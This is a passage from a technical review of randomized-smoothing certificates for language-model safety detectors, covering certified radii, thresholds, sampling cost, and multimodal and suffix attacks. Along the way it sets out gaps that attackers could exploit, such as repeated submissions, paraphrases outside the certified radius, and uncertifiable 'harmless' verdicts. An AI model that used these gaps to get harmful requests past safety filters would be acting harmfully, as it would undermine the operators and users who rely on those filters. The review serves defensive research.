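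| 2 | 5.24 | 4.54 | 3.26 | 0.70 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 8.36 | 6.16 | 5.34 | 2.20 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 14.60 | 7.96 | 6.62 | 6.64 | 1.34 |

The gap between the two ceilings grows from 0.02 to 6.64, while the certificate stays 0.82 to 1.34 tokens from the Bayesian Bound. Chen and colleagues conclude that most of the widening gap comes from the smoothing, not the knapsack solver. The numbers support this conclusion, subject to some reservations about what they measure.

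Both ceilings depend on the authors' own annotations. The authors estimated $K$ once for each request and collected no independent annotations, so nobody knows how much another reader would disagree. For repeated requests, they multiplied the estimate by the number of repetitions, so the Human Bound grows linearly with that number by construction.

Their explanation for the growing gap also seems doubtful. They write that in a longer request the noise is increasingly likely to remove the information needed to recognize the harmful intent. But repetition makes the noise less likely to destroy every critical token, since $\beta^K$ shrinks as $K$ grows. The overlap between the clean and the attacked noise keeps the Bayesian Bound low. At $\beta=0.25$, the noise hides eight changed tokens with probability 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, which is already below the threshold.

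A different noise level would therefore close much of the gap. For a request with $K=15$, the Human Bound is 14. With the threshold unchanged, the same ceiling for masking is seven tokens at $\beta=0.25$ and 13 at $\beta=0.5$. A real detector would have to recognize requests with half their tokens missing to get near 13, but the table's limit of about eight tokens depends on the chosen noise level and threshold.

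Sampling explains part of the other gap. The Bayesian Bound assumes the clean score is known exactly, but a million copies can certify at most seven tokens at this noise level. With five repetitions, any detector limited to a million copies therefore falls at least 0.96 tokens short of the bound, out of a remaining gap of 1.34.

A learned detector can exceed both bounds. When GPT-4o filled in the masks before classification, the average certified radius for unrepeated requests was 2.76, above the estimated Human Bound of 2.12. The certificate can still be correct, because it guarantees only that the detector will still label the changed text "unsafe", even if the text no longer has an unsafe meaning. A model that guesses missing words from their context can also flag a copy in which the noise has hidden all the critical tokens, which violates the assumption behind the Bayesian Bound.

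### Scores at other reference inputs

Since the solver already makes the best use of the clean score, only additional information can raise the bound. Chen and colleagues propose measuring the smoothed detector at several reference inputs and adding each result as a constraint:

$$\min_{0\le h\le1}\ \mathbb{E}_Q[h]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{P_1}[h]=p_{A,1},\quad \mathbb{E}_{P_2}[h]=p_{A,2},\ \dots$$

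Here $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the noise distributions around the reference inputs. This minimization is a linear program, meaning that its objective and constraints are all linear. Adding a constraint can only remove candidate functions, so the bound never falls when the scores are known exactly.

The one-token example shows how a second score helps. The uniform kernel keeps a word with probability 0.4 and turns it into each of the other three with probability 0.2. The clean text "poison" has a score of 0.7, and the bound for the attacked text "soup" is 0.5. Suppose the operator also measures the text "tea" and gets a score of 0.5. The noise around "poison" and the noise around "tea" differ only in the probabilities of these two words, so the difference between the scores is

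$$0.2\,\big(h(\text{poison})-h(\text{tea})\big)=0.2.$$

This forces the detector to output 1 on "poison" and 0 on "tea". "Poison" contributes 0.4 to the clean score and "rice" at most 0.2, so "soup" must contribute at least 0.1. The detector's output on "soup" is then at least 0.5, which raises the bound for the attacked text from 0.5 to 0.6. The second measurement raises the bound because it places part of the missing clean score at "tea", so not all of it can be lost at "soup". A reference score of 0.65 would have left the bound at 0.5.

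The drawbacks of adding reference inputs are partly statistical. Each input needs its own noisy copies and its own confidence interval, and all the intervals must hold simultaneously. If the operator splits the allowed error among the intervals and a new score turns out to be uninformative, the final bound can fall slightly.

The computation also gets harder. Chen and colleagues warn that the greedy algorithm may no longer work with several constraints. The symmetry that allowed one check for each number of edits is also lost, because a reference text singles out particular positions and words, and attacks with the same number of edits can differ in how closely they resemble it. The defender would have to solve many linear programs or find a new argument that covers them together. Using the attacked text itself as a reference would give its score directly, but doing this for every attack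 would require the enumeration that smoothing was meant to avoid.

### Several kinds of noise

The operator can also get more information from the clean input by measuring it under several noise distributions, as *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* proposes for images. The deployed classifier still uses only one of these distributions, so the extra measurements do not reduce its accuracy.

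The worst case now follows from a generalized Neyman-Pearson lemma, which Chernoff and Scheffé published in 1952. In place of one cutoff $t$ there is a weight $k_i$ for each measured distribution $P_i$, and the worst-case function says yes where

$$Q(z)\le \sum_i k_i\,P_i(z).$$

The proof is the earlier one with more terms. For any function $h$ with values between 0 and 1, the product of $h-h^*$ and $Q-\sum_i k_iP_i$ is never negative, and adding it up over all $z$ gives

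$$\mathbb{E}_Q[h]-\mathbb{E}_Q[h^*]\ \ge\ \sum_i k_i\big(\mathbb{E}_{P_i}[h]-\mathbb{E}_{P_i}[h^*]\big).$$

The right-hand side is zero if $h$ and $h^*$ have the same measured scores. The lemma also applies to reference inputs, where some weights can be negative, like the weight for "tea" in the example.

The paper examines how much a bound based on a single measurement can lose by comparing the usual bound with the perfect certificate, which is the lowest score of the actual classifier under any allowed attack. In one case, the noise is drawn evenly from a ball around the image. If the image consists of 3,072 numbers and the attacker shifts it by a tenth of the ball's radius, the clean and attacked balls share only about 0.6% of their volume. A classifier that outputs yes everywhere then has a perfect certificate of 1 but gets a guarantee of only 0.006, because the measurement doesn't rule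 out a no outside the clean ball. For the cone-shaped and bent boundaries that the paper analyses, the loss grows with the sharpness of the bend and the number of dimensions.

The paper also looks for signs of this loss in trained networks. If the single-noise bound were exact for an image, the score would have to fall when the ball of noise got slightly larger. On CIFAR-10, the score rose for nearly half of the correctly classified images, so the single-noise bound was too low for them.

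In principle, enough measurements remove the loss. The proof uses a grid of small cubes covering the input space. Measuring the classifier with noise confined to each cube brings the bound as close as desired to the perfect certificate, but the number of cubes grows exponentially with the dimension. Prior knowledge can greatly reduce the number of measurements needed. If the operator knows that the boundary is a cone with its tip at the input, two balls of different sizes are enough to determine its angle and hence the perfect certificate.

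Choosing the weights $k_i$ is the main practical obstacle, because testing each choice requires estimating probabilities in a space with thousands of dimensions. With Gaussian noise for the extra measurements, symmetry reduces the sampling to two dimensions. With $n$ kinds of uniform noise, there are at most $2^n$ worst-case sets to compare. Even so, the paper describes fitting the weights as difficult and leaves a working implementation to future research. It also reviews attempts to use the slope of the smoothed score as extra information. Using the slope enlarges the radius, but measuring it takes a lot of computation.

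For tokens, measuring the detector at extra masking rates can improve the guarantee only up to a limit, regardless of how much computation is used. Masked copies of the clean text never show the attacker's replacement, whatever the masking rate, so these measurements cannot rule out a detector that passes every copy in which the replacement is visible. The guaranteed score for $d$ changes therefore cannot exceed $\beta^d$, where $\beta$ is the masking rate used by the deployed detector. The operator can exceed this limit only by measuring the detector on texts that contain other words.

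### Known structure

Knowing how the classifier works can replace extra measurements. Lee and colleagues show this for a decision tree, which classifies an input through a series of yes-or-no questions. In their trees, each input feature appears in at most one question. The smoothed score at any question is the average of the scores of its two branches, weighted by the probability that the noisy input takes each branch. Changing a feature swaps the two weights at its question and affects nothing else. A program can therefore compute the exact worst-case score by working up from the bottom of the tree and finding, at each question, the worst way to divide $d$ changes between the two branches.

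On a dataset that describes molecules by 1,024 binary features, the exact score exceeded the black-box bound by an average of 0.358 for one change and 0.402 for two. These are large differences on a scale from 0 to 1, but the exact score can be calculated only because the trees are so simple.

A more general kind of structure is a Lipschitz limit, which caps how fast a function's output can change as its input changes. Gaussian smoothing always imposes one on the smoothed classifier, whose transformed score $\Phi^{-1}(\text{score})$ changes by at most $1/\sigma$ per unit of distance, whatever the base classifier (*Lipschitz Thinking*, 2026). A limit on the base classifier adds information, but this one does not, because it comes from the noise alone and gives back the standard Gaussian certificate.

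Suppose we know that changing one visible token never changes a detector's graded score by more than 0.2. Under masking with $\beta=0.25$, an attacked token is visible in three quarters of the copies, so each change lowers the average score by at most 0.75 × 0.2, or 0.15. If the clean score is 0.97, three changes leave a score of at least 0.52, which certifies three changes under majority vote. The black-box bound allows a drop of 0.75 for the first change, so it certifies none.

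The limit would have to hold for every pair of texts that differ in one visible token, including gibberish. A detector that outputs only 0 or 1 can satisfy it only if its verdict never changes, so the operator would need graded scores and a proof that the network producing them satisfies the limit. For images, Delattre and colleagues derived a certified radius from Lipschitz continuity in 2025 and found that local limits, which apply only near a particular input, were crucial for tighter certificates. Chen and colleagues list Lipschitz limits for text detectors as future work.

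## What certificates for language-model safety detectors show

Chen and colleagues tested their certificates on 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public collection of about 500 harmful requests and statements. For each request, they drew a million noisy copies, computed a 99% confidence bound for that request alone, and certified the verdict "harmful" at a threshold of 4.6 × 10⁻⁵. The best detector's certificates covered about two changed tokens on average and depended heavily on the low threshold.

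### Radii on AdvBench

The four detectors are general-purpose language models instructed to answer only "Safe" or "Unsafe", and to choose "Safe" if harmful intent is unclear. Chen and colleagues decided against a purpose-built detector from the Llama 3 family because it flagged more harmless prompts in their tests. The detectors classify noisy copies after the diffusion language model has repaired them.

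The table gives the average certified radius at $\beta=0.1$.

| Noise | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking (tokens) | 1.00 | 1.92 | 1.82 | 2.00 |
| Uniform (tokens) | 1.02 | 1.86 | 1.54 | 2.02 |
| Uniform (characters) | 2.25 | 3.24 | 3.16 | 3.84 |

GPT-4o's certified radii under masking and uniform noise differ by one token on one of the 50 requests. A radius of two under masking means the detector flags at least 99% of the noisy copies. GPT-4o's average radii are close to 2.12, the Human Bound that Chen and colleagues estimated for these requests.

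The last row uses SmoothLLM's character noise, but its radii come from the knapsack calculation and do not depend on SmoothLLM's assumption about unstable attacks. A radius of 3.84 characters is not a stronger guarantee than a radius of two tokens, because turning "poison" into "season" changes three characters but possibly only one token.

These models date from 2023 and 2024. The 2026 studies by Delattre and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues also use older models, LLaVAGuard and Llama 3. A newer model would probably recognize more of the noisy copies and so get larger radii, but this noise level and threshold cap the radius at four tokens.

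Known attacks give only loose upper limits on the robustness of randomized defences, so the true radii could be well above the certified ones.

### What the suffix radius counts

Many attacks leave the harmful request unchanged and append text to it. For this setting, Chen and colleagues append 20 repetitions of a padding string to the request and apply noise to everything after the first ten tokens. With Llama-3-8B and $\beta=0.25$, the average radius is 6.57 tokens for masking, 6.41 tokens for uniform noise and 5.26 characters for SmoothLLM.

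An earlier version of the paper described the 6.41 as an average suffix length, which the latest version corrects. The radius counts substitutions within the noisy region and does not certify a suffix of arbitrary length. It is equivalent to a suffix length only if the operator pads every prompt to the same total length. Adding 20 padding strings to each prompt is not enough, because a suffix then moves the padding.

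The suffix radii are larger partly because the noise leaves much of the request unchanged. One of the paper's examples, "Write a convincing anonymous death threat", has only six words, so the ten protected tokens probably contain all of it. The attacker is not allowed to change those tokens either.

The suffix radii also say little about the detector, because they are close to the highest values that the noise level and threshold allow.

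| $\beta$ | Average masking radius | Largest possible radius with a million copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.87 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 6.57 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 12.35 | 14 |

At $\beta=1$, masking hides everything after the first ten tokens, so nothing the attacker writes there can affect the verdict, and the reported radius is infinite. Chen and colleagues warn that this would be misleading, since a short suffix such as "Do not answer this" can reasonably make a harmful request benign. They also note that a suffix certificate must hold for every length up to its radius. A defence that always deletes the last two tokens would stop every two-token suffix but could still fail against a one-token suffix.

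### One flagged copy in 22,000

At a threshold of 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, the smoothed detector blocks a prompt if the base detector would flag about 46 of every million noisy copies. Chen and colleagues recomputed the AdvBench radii for higher thresholds, averaging over Vicuna, Llama-2 and GPT-4o at $\beta=0.1$.

| Threshold $\tau$ | Masking | Uniform |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.64 | 1.63 |
| 0.0001 | 1.39 | 1.37 |
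| 0.001 | 1.15 | 1.11 |
| 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros follow from the noise level and would be the same for a perfect detector. At $\beta=0.1$, masking hides a changed token in only a tenth of the copies, so the guaranteed score after one edit cannot exceed 0.1, and any guarantee computed from a finite sample is below 0.1. With a realistic vocabulary, uniform noise has practically the same limit.

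More noise raises this limit but makes the requests harder to recognize. To certify one changed token by majority vote, $\beta$ must be above one half. Chen and colleagues measured Llama-3-8B on 50 requests with masking at $\beta=0.75$ and found an average radius of 0.86 at the low threshold, so the radii add up to 43. At this noise level, a majority-vote certificate for one changed token requires a clean score of at least 0.75, and a request with that score has a radius of at least four at the low threshold. At most ten of the requests could therefore have such a certificate. By the same argument, none could at $\beta=0.9$, where the average radius is 0.12.

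### Where the threshold comes from

The threshold follows from the size of a calibration sample. Chen and colleagues took harmless prompts from MT-Bench, a set of questions for testing chat assistants, and drew 100,000 noisy copies of each. If the detector flags none of them, the 99% upper confidence bound on the prompt's score is

$$1-0.01^{1/100{,}000}\approx 4.6\times10^{-5}.$$

With 10,000 copies per prompt, the same reasoning would have given a threshold ten times as high and smaller radii. With a million copies and still no flags, the threshold would have been 4.6 × 10⁻⁶, and the largest possible radius at $\beta=0.1$ would have risen from four tokens to five.

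This calibration does not establish how often the smoothed detector blocks harmless prompts. The bound applies to each prompt separately, and Chen and colleagues used the same prompts to choose the threshold, so they do not present the result as an independent estimate of the false-positive rate. A test on new prompts would also need to be large. If 80 harmless prompts drawn at random from real traffic all stay below the threshold, the 99% confidence upper bound on the share of harmless traffic above it is still 5.6%. Showing that this share is below 0.1% at the same confidence would take about 4,600 prompts with no failures.

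With such a low threshold, even rare mistakes in the repair step can get a harmless prompt blocked. Suppose the prompt is "how to season soup", $\beta=0.1$, and the detector flags a copy only if the repair model replaces a masked "season" with "poison". The noise masks "season" in a tenth of the copies, so the smoothed detector would block this prompt if the repair model made that mistake more than about once in 2,200 attempts.

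Delattre and colleagues defend the low threshold as conservative, because an attack succeeds only if it pushes the "unsafe" probability below 0.0046%. The blocking policy is conservative, since it stops a prompt on very slight evidence, but that does not make the certificate stronger. Keeping a score above 0.0046% is much easier than keeping it above 50%, and the lower threshold also makes the detector block more of users' harmless prompts.

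### The cost of using the smoothed detector

The certificate concerns the average over all possible noisy copies, but a deployed detector must decide from a finite sample. Suppose the operator draws $n$ copies and blocks the prompt if the base detector flags any of them. An attacked prompt with a score exactly at the threshold gets at least one flag with probability $1-(1-\tau)^n$. For this to be 99%, the operator needs

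$$n=\frac{\ln 0.01}{\ln(1-\tau)}\approx 100{,}000.$$

This equals the number of calibration copies because the two calculations use the same equation.

Clearly harmful requests take little compute, since the operator can stop at the first flag, but harmless prompts need all 100,000 copies. Delattre and colleagues report about 44 seconds for 10,000 text-only copies on one H100 GPU. At that speed, each harmless prompt would take more than seven minutes, and a service with a million of them a day would need about 5,100 H100s running constantly.

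Blocking at the first flag also stops some prompts below the threshold. A harmless prompt with a score of 10⁻⁵, less than a quarter of the threshold, would have a 63% chance of getting at least one flag in 100,000 copies. If the operator instead used about 250,000 copies and blocked at five flags, it would still catch 99% of prompts at the threshold and would pass 99% of prompts at a tenth of the threshold.

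Drawing fewer copies in effect raises the threshold. The next table gives the lowest score that the first-flag rule catches with 99% probability and the largest radius that masking could then support for a nearly perfect detector.

| Copies per prompt in use | Lowest score caught | Largest radius, $\beta=0.1$ | Largest radius, $\beta=0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.045 | 1 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 0.0046 | 2 | 3 |
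| 10,000 | 0.00046 | 3 | 5 |
| 100,000 | 0.000046 | 4 | 7 |

At $\beta=0.1$, each additional token requires ten times as many detector runs on every harmless prompt. A service that certifies with a million copies but decides using only 100 would catch a prompt at the threshold less than 0.5% of the time.

Even with 100,000 copies, a prompt at the threshold has a 1% chance of getting through on each attempt. If the operator draws new noise for every submission, someone who sends the same prompt 100 times has a 63% chance of getting it through at least once. The certificate doesn't limit the number of attempts, so the operator would have to limit them separately.

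### Prompts that combine text and an image

Delattre and colleagues tested their joint certificate on cases where neither the text nor the image is harmful alone, but the combination is. They used an image-editing model to remove the writing from images in Hateful Memes, a public dataset. They then kept the 400 text-image pairs that LLaVAGuard, a safety detector for text and images, classified as unsafe together but safe separately. The attacker may append tokens to the text and shift the image by a limited Euclidean distance.

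| Noise | Average image radius | Average text budget (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 3.99 | 0 |
| Text only | 0 | 3.26 |
| Both | 3.76 with one appended token | 3.07 |

These averages cover only 100 examples, which Delattre and colleagues selected because at least one method could certify them. If the other 300 had no text certificate, the joint method's average text budget over all 400 would be about 0.77 tokens.

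The image radii depend on the low threshold too. Under Gaussian noise, the certified radius is $\sigma\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(\tau)\big)$, and $\Phi^{-1}(4.6\times10^{-5})$ is about −3.91. With $\sigma=1$, a detector that flags only half of the noisy images therefore gets a radius of 3.91, almost the reported average. Under majority vote its radius would be zero. (The experiments use $\sigma=0.5$ and $\sigma=1$. With 10,000 copies, $\sigma=0.5$ cannot give a radius above about 3.6, so the averages seem to come from $\sigma=1$.)

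The results are much weaker when the attacker may replace any token in the text. The average text budget is then 1.02 with text noise alone and 0.33 with both kinds of noise. Noise on the whole text often destroys the meaning used for detection. At $\beta=0.25$ and without image noise, whole-text noise cuts the detector's accuracy on these examples from 100% to 32%, while noise on the suffix alone cuts accuracy to 95%.

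On a second benchmark, MM-SafetyBench, only 7.5% of the 1,680 samples were harmful solely because of the combination of text and image. For these samples, the average text budget was 3.62 tokens and the average image radius was 3.37, so the main results do not seem to be limited to memes.

A comparison with MMCert, a rival method that hides random parts of both inputs, is harder to accept. Delattre and colleagues report that with half of each input hidden, none of 100 examples scored above the threshold, although the average score was 0.12. An average that high means at least one example scored above 4.6 × 10⁻⁵. The comparison must therefore have used a much higher threshold for MMCert, which might have certified some of the examples at the lower one.

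### An attack test that could not find a violation

Delattre and colleagues also tested the certificates by attacking 20 examples, estimating each score from 1,000 noisy copies. They reported a "safe" rate of 74% at the certified budgets and 90% with four extra tokens. They define this rate as the share of trials that cross the decision threshold, but then discuss it as the probability of a "safe" verdict. Only the second meaning fits their conclusion that no attack broke a certificate, because an attack breaks one only if it raises the "safe" probability above 99.995%.

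A test with 1,000 copies could not have confirmed a violation, because even if an attack removed every flag, the 99% upper bound on the score would be 0.0046, which is 100 times the threshold. In a test of that size, a prompt exactly at the threshold gets no flags 95.5% of the time, and a prompt with ten times that score gets none 63% of the time. Confirming a violation at 99% confidence would take about 100,000 copies without a flag.

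The test can also provide evidence against a violation. If the score were at or below the threshold, the chance of even one flag in 1,000 copies would be at most 4.5%, so an example with many flags almost certainly has no violation. An average "safe" rate of 74% suggests that many examples had many flags, but a few may have had none. The outcome also depends heavily on the threshold. Under attacks within the certified budgets, about three quarters of the verdicts were "safe", so a majority vote would have let many of these prompts through.

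### From a certified detector to a secure system

As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, certifying a detector does not certify the system around it. Their framework can also be applied to a language model's answers, with a judge that scores safe answers 1 and unsafe ones 0. But when $d$ tokens are changed, masking can never guarantee a score above $\beta^d$. With $\beta=0.25$ and two changed tokens, the best possible certificate would guarantee only a 6% probability that the answer is safe. A detector can use such a small guarantee because one flag is enough to block a prompt, but 6% is too low to justify releasing an answer.

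Some papers claim more than this. Cheng and colleagues call their result a deterministic certificate of safety, although their procedure estimates the score from random samples and relies on a confidence bound.

Counting edits also misses paraphrases. Rewording a request can change nearly every token while keeping its meaning, which puts it far outside a radius of two. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees are less effective against long, natural-looking prompts. In one test with such prompts, Vicuna refused 66% of the time without a defence, 30% with masking and 16% with uniform noise. This suggests that smoothing can make a model less safe against attacks outside the certified radius. It doesn't contradict any certificate, because the test covered the language model's own answers and counted refusals by looking for set phrases.

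Small edits can also make a harmful request harmless, and if the edit is within the certified radius, the certificate guarantees a false alarm. If "hack" and "log" are single tokens and a request to "hack into" a corporate network has a certified radius of at least one, the smoothed detector must also block a request to "log into" it. General questions like those in MT-Bench are unlikely to include harmless requests this similar to harmful ones, so the calibration probably misses many of these false alarms.

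Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet imply security. Their main point is that a certificate measures the distance to the nearest input with a different verdict. It doesn't show whether the present verdict is correct or whether someone has already altered the input, and an attacked input can also have a certificate. They give the example of a classifier that returns the same class with a score of 0.75 for every input, which can certify everything but is useless. A safety detector that flags every prompt would likewise get the largest possible radii, so a radius means little without a false-positive rate.

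Cullen and colleagues also worry that certificates can help attackers by showing where no successful attack exists, so they want only people with trusted access to the model to see the certificates. They also worry that operators may neglect other protections because of the word "guarantee", which would make certificates what they call security theatre.

In *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) argue that testing against known attacks can only show that those attacks fail, while a certificate also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, as long as they stay within the bound. They see resistance to small changes as a minimum requirement for security-critical uses. They doubt that anyone could certify against all changes that preserve meaning, because meaning has no formal definition and an attacker could also fool a model used to judge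 similarity.

They also describe a use that partly answers the point about altered inputs, in which the operator computes a certificate for each incoming input and acts only on certified verdicts. If the attacker made no more changes than the certificate covers, the altered input must get the same verdict as the original.

For a safety detector with a very low threshold, only the verdict "harmful" can be certified. Under masking at $\beta=0.1$, a prompt with no flags could have a score of up to 0.9 after one change, so no "harmless" verdict can have a certificate. When a prompt passes, the operator therefore cannot tell whether it is one edit away from a harmful request. Protection has to come from certificates computed in advance for known harmful requests.

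Mangal and colleagues also prove that a classifier's accuracy under any bounded attack is at least the share of inputs on which it is both correct and certified. The proof assumes that the correct label stays the same throughout the certified region. This assumption is reasonable for tiny changes to an image, but it fails for text if the allowed edits can turn "hack" into "log".

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Cullen and colleagues accept that a certificate rules out every attack within its bound, and object mainly to how researchers present this guarantee. For a 20-token request and the vocabulary of OpenAI's open-weight models, a certificate with a radius of two rules out about 7.7 trillion two-token substitutions, but it does not cover adding the word "please" at the front.
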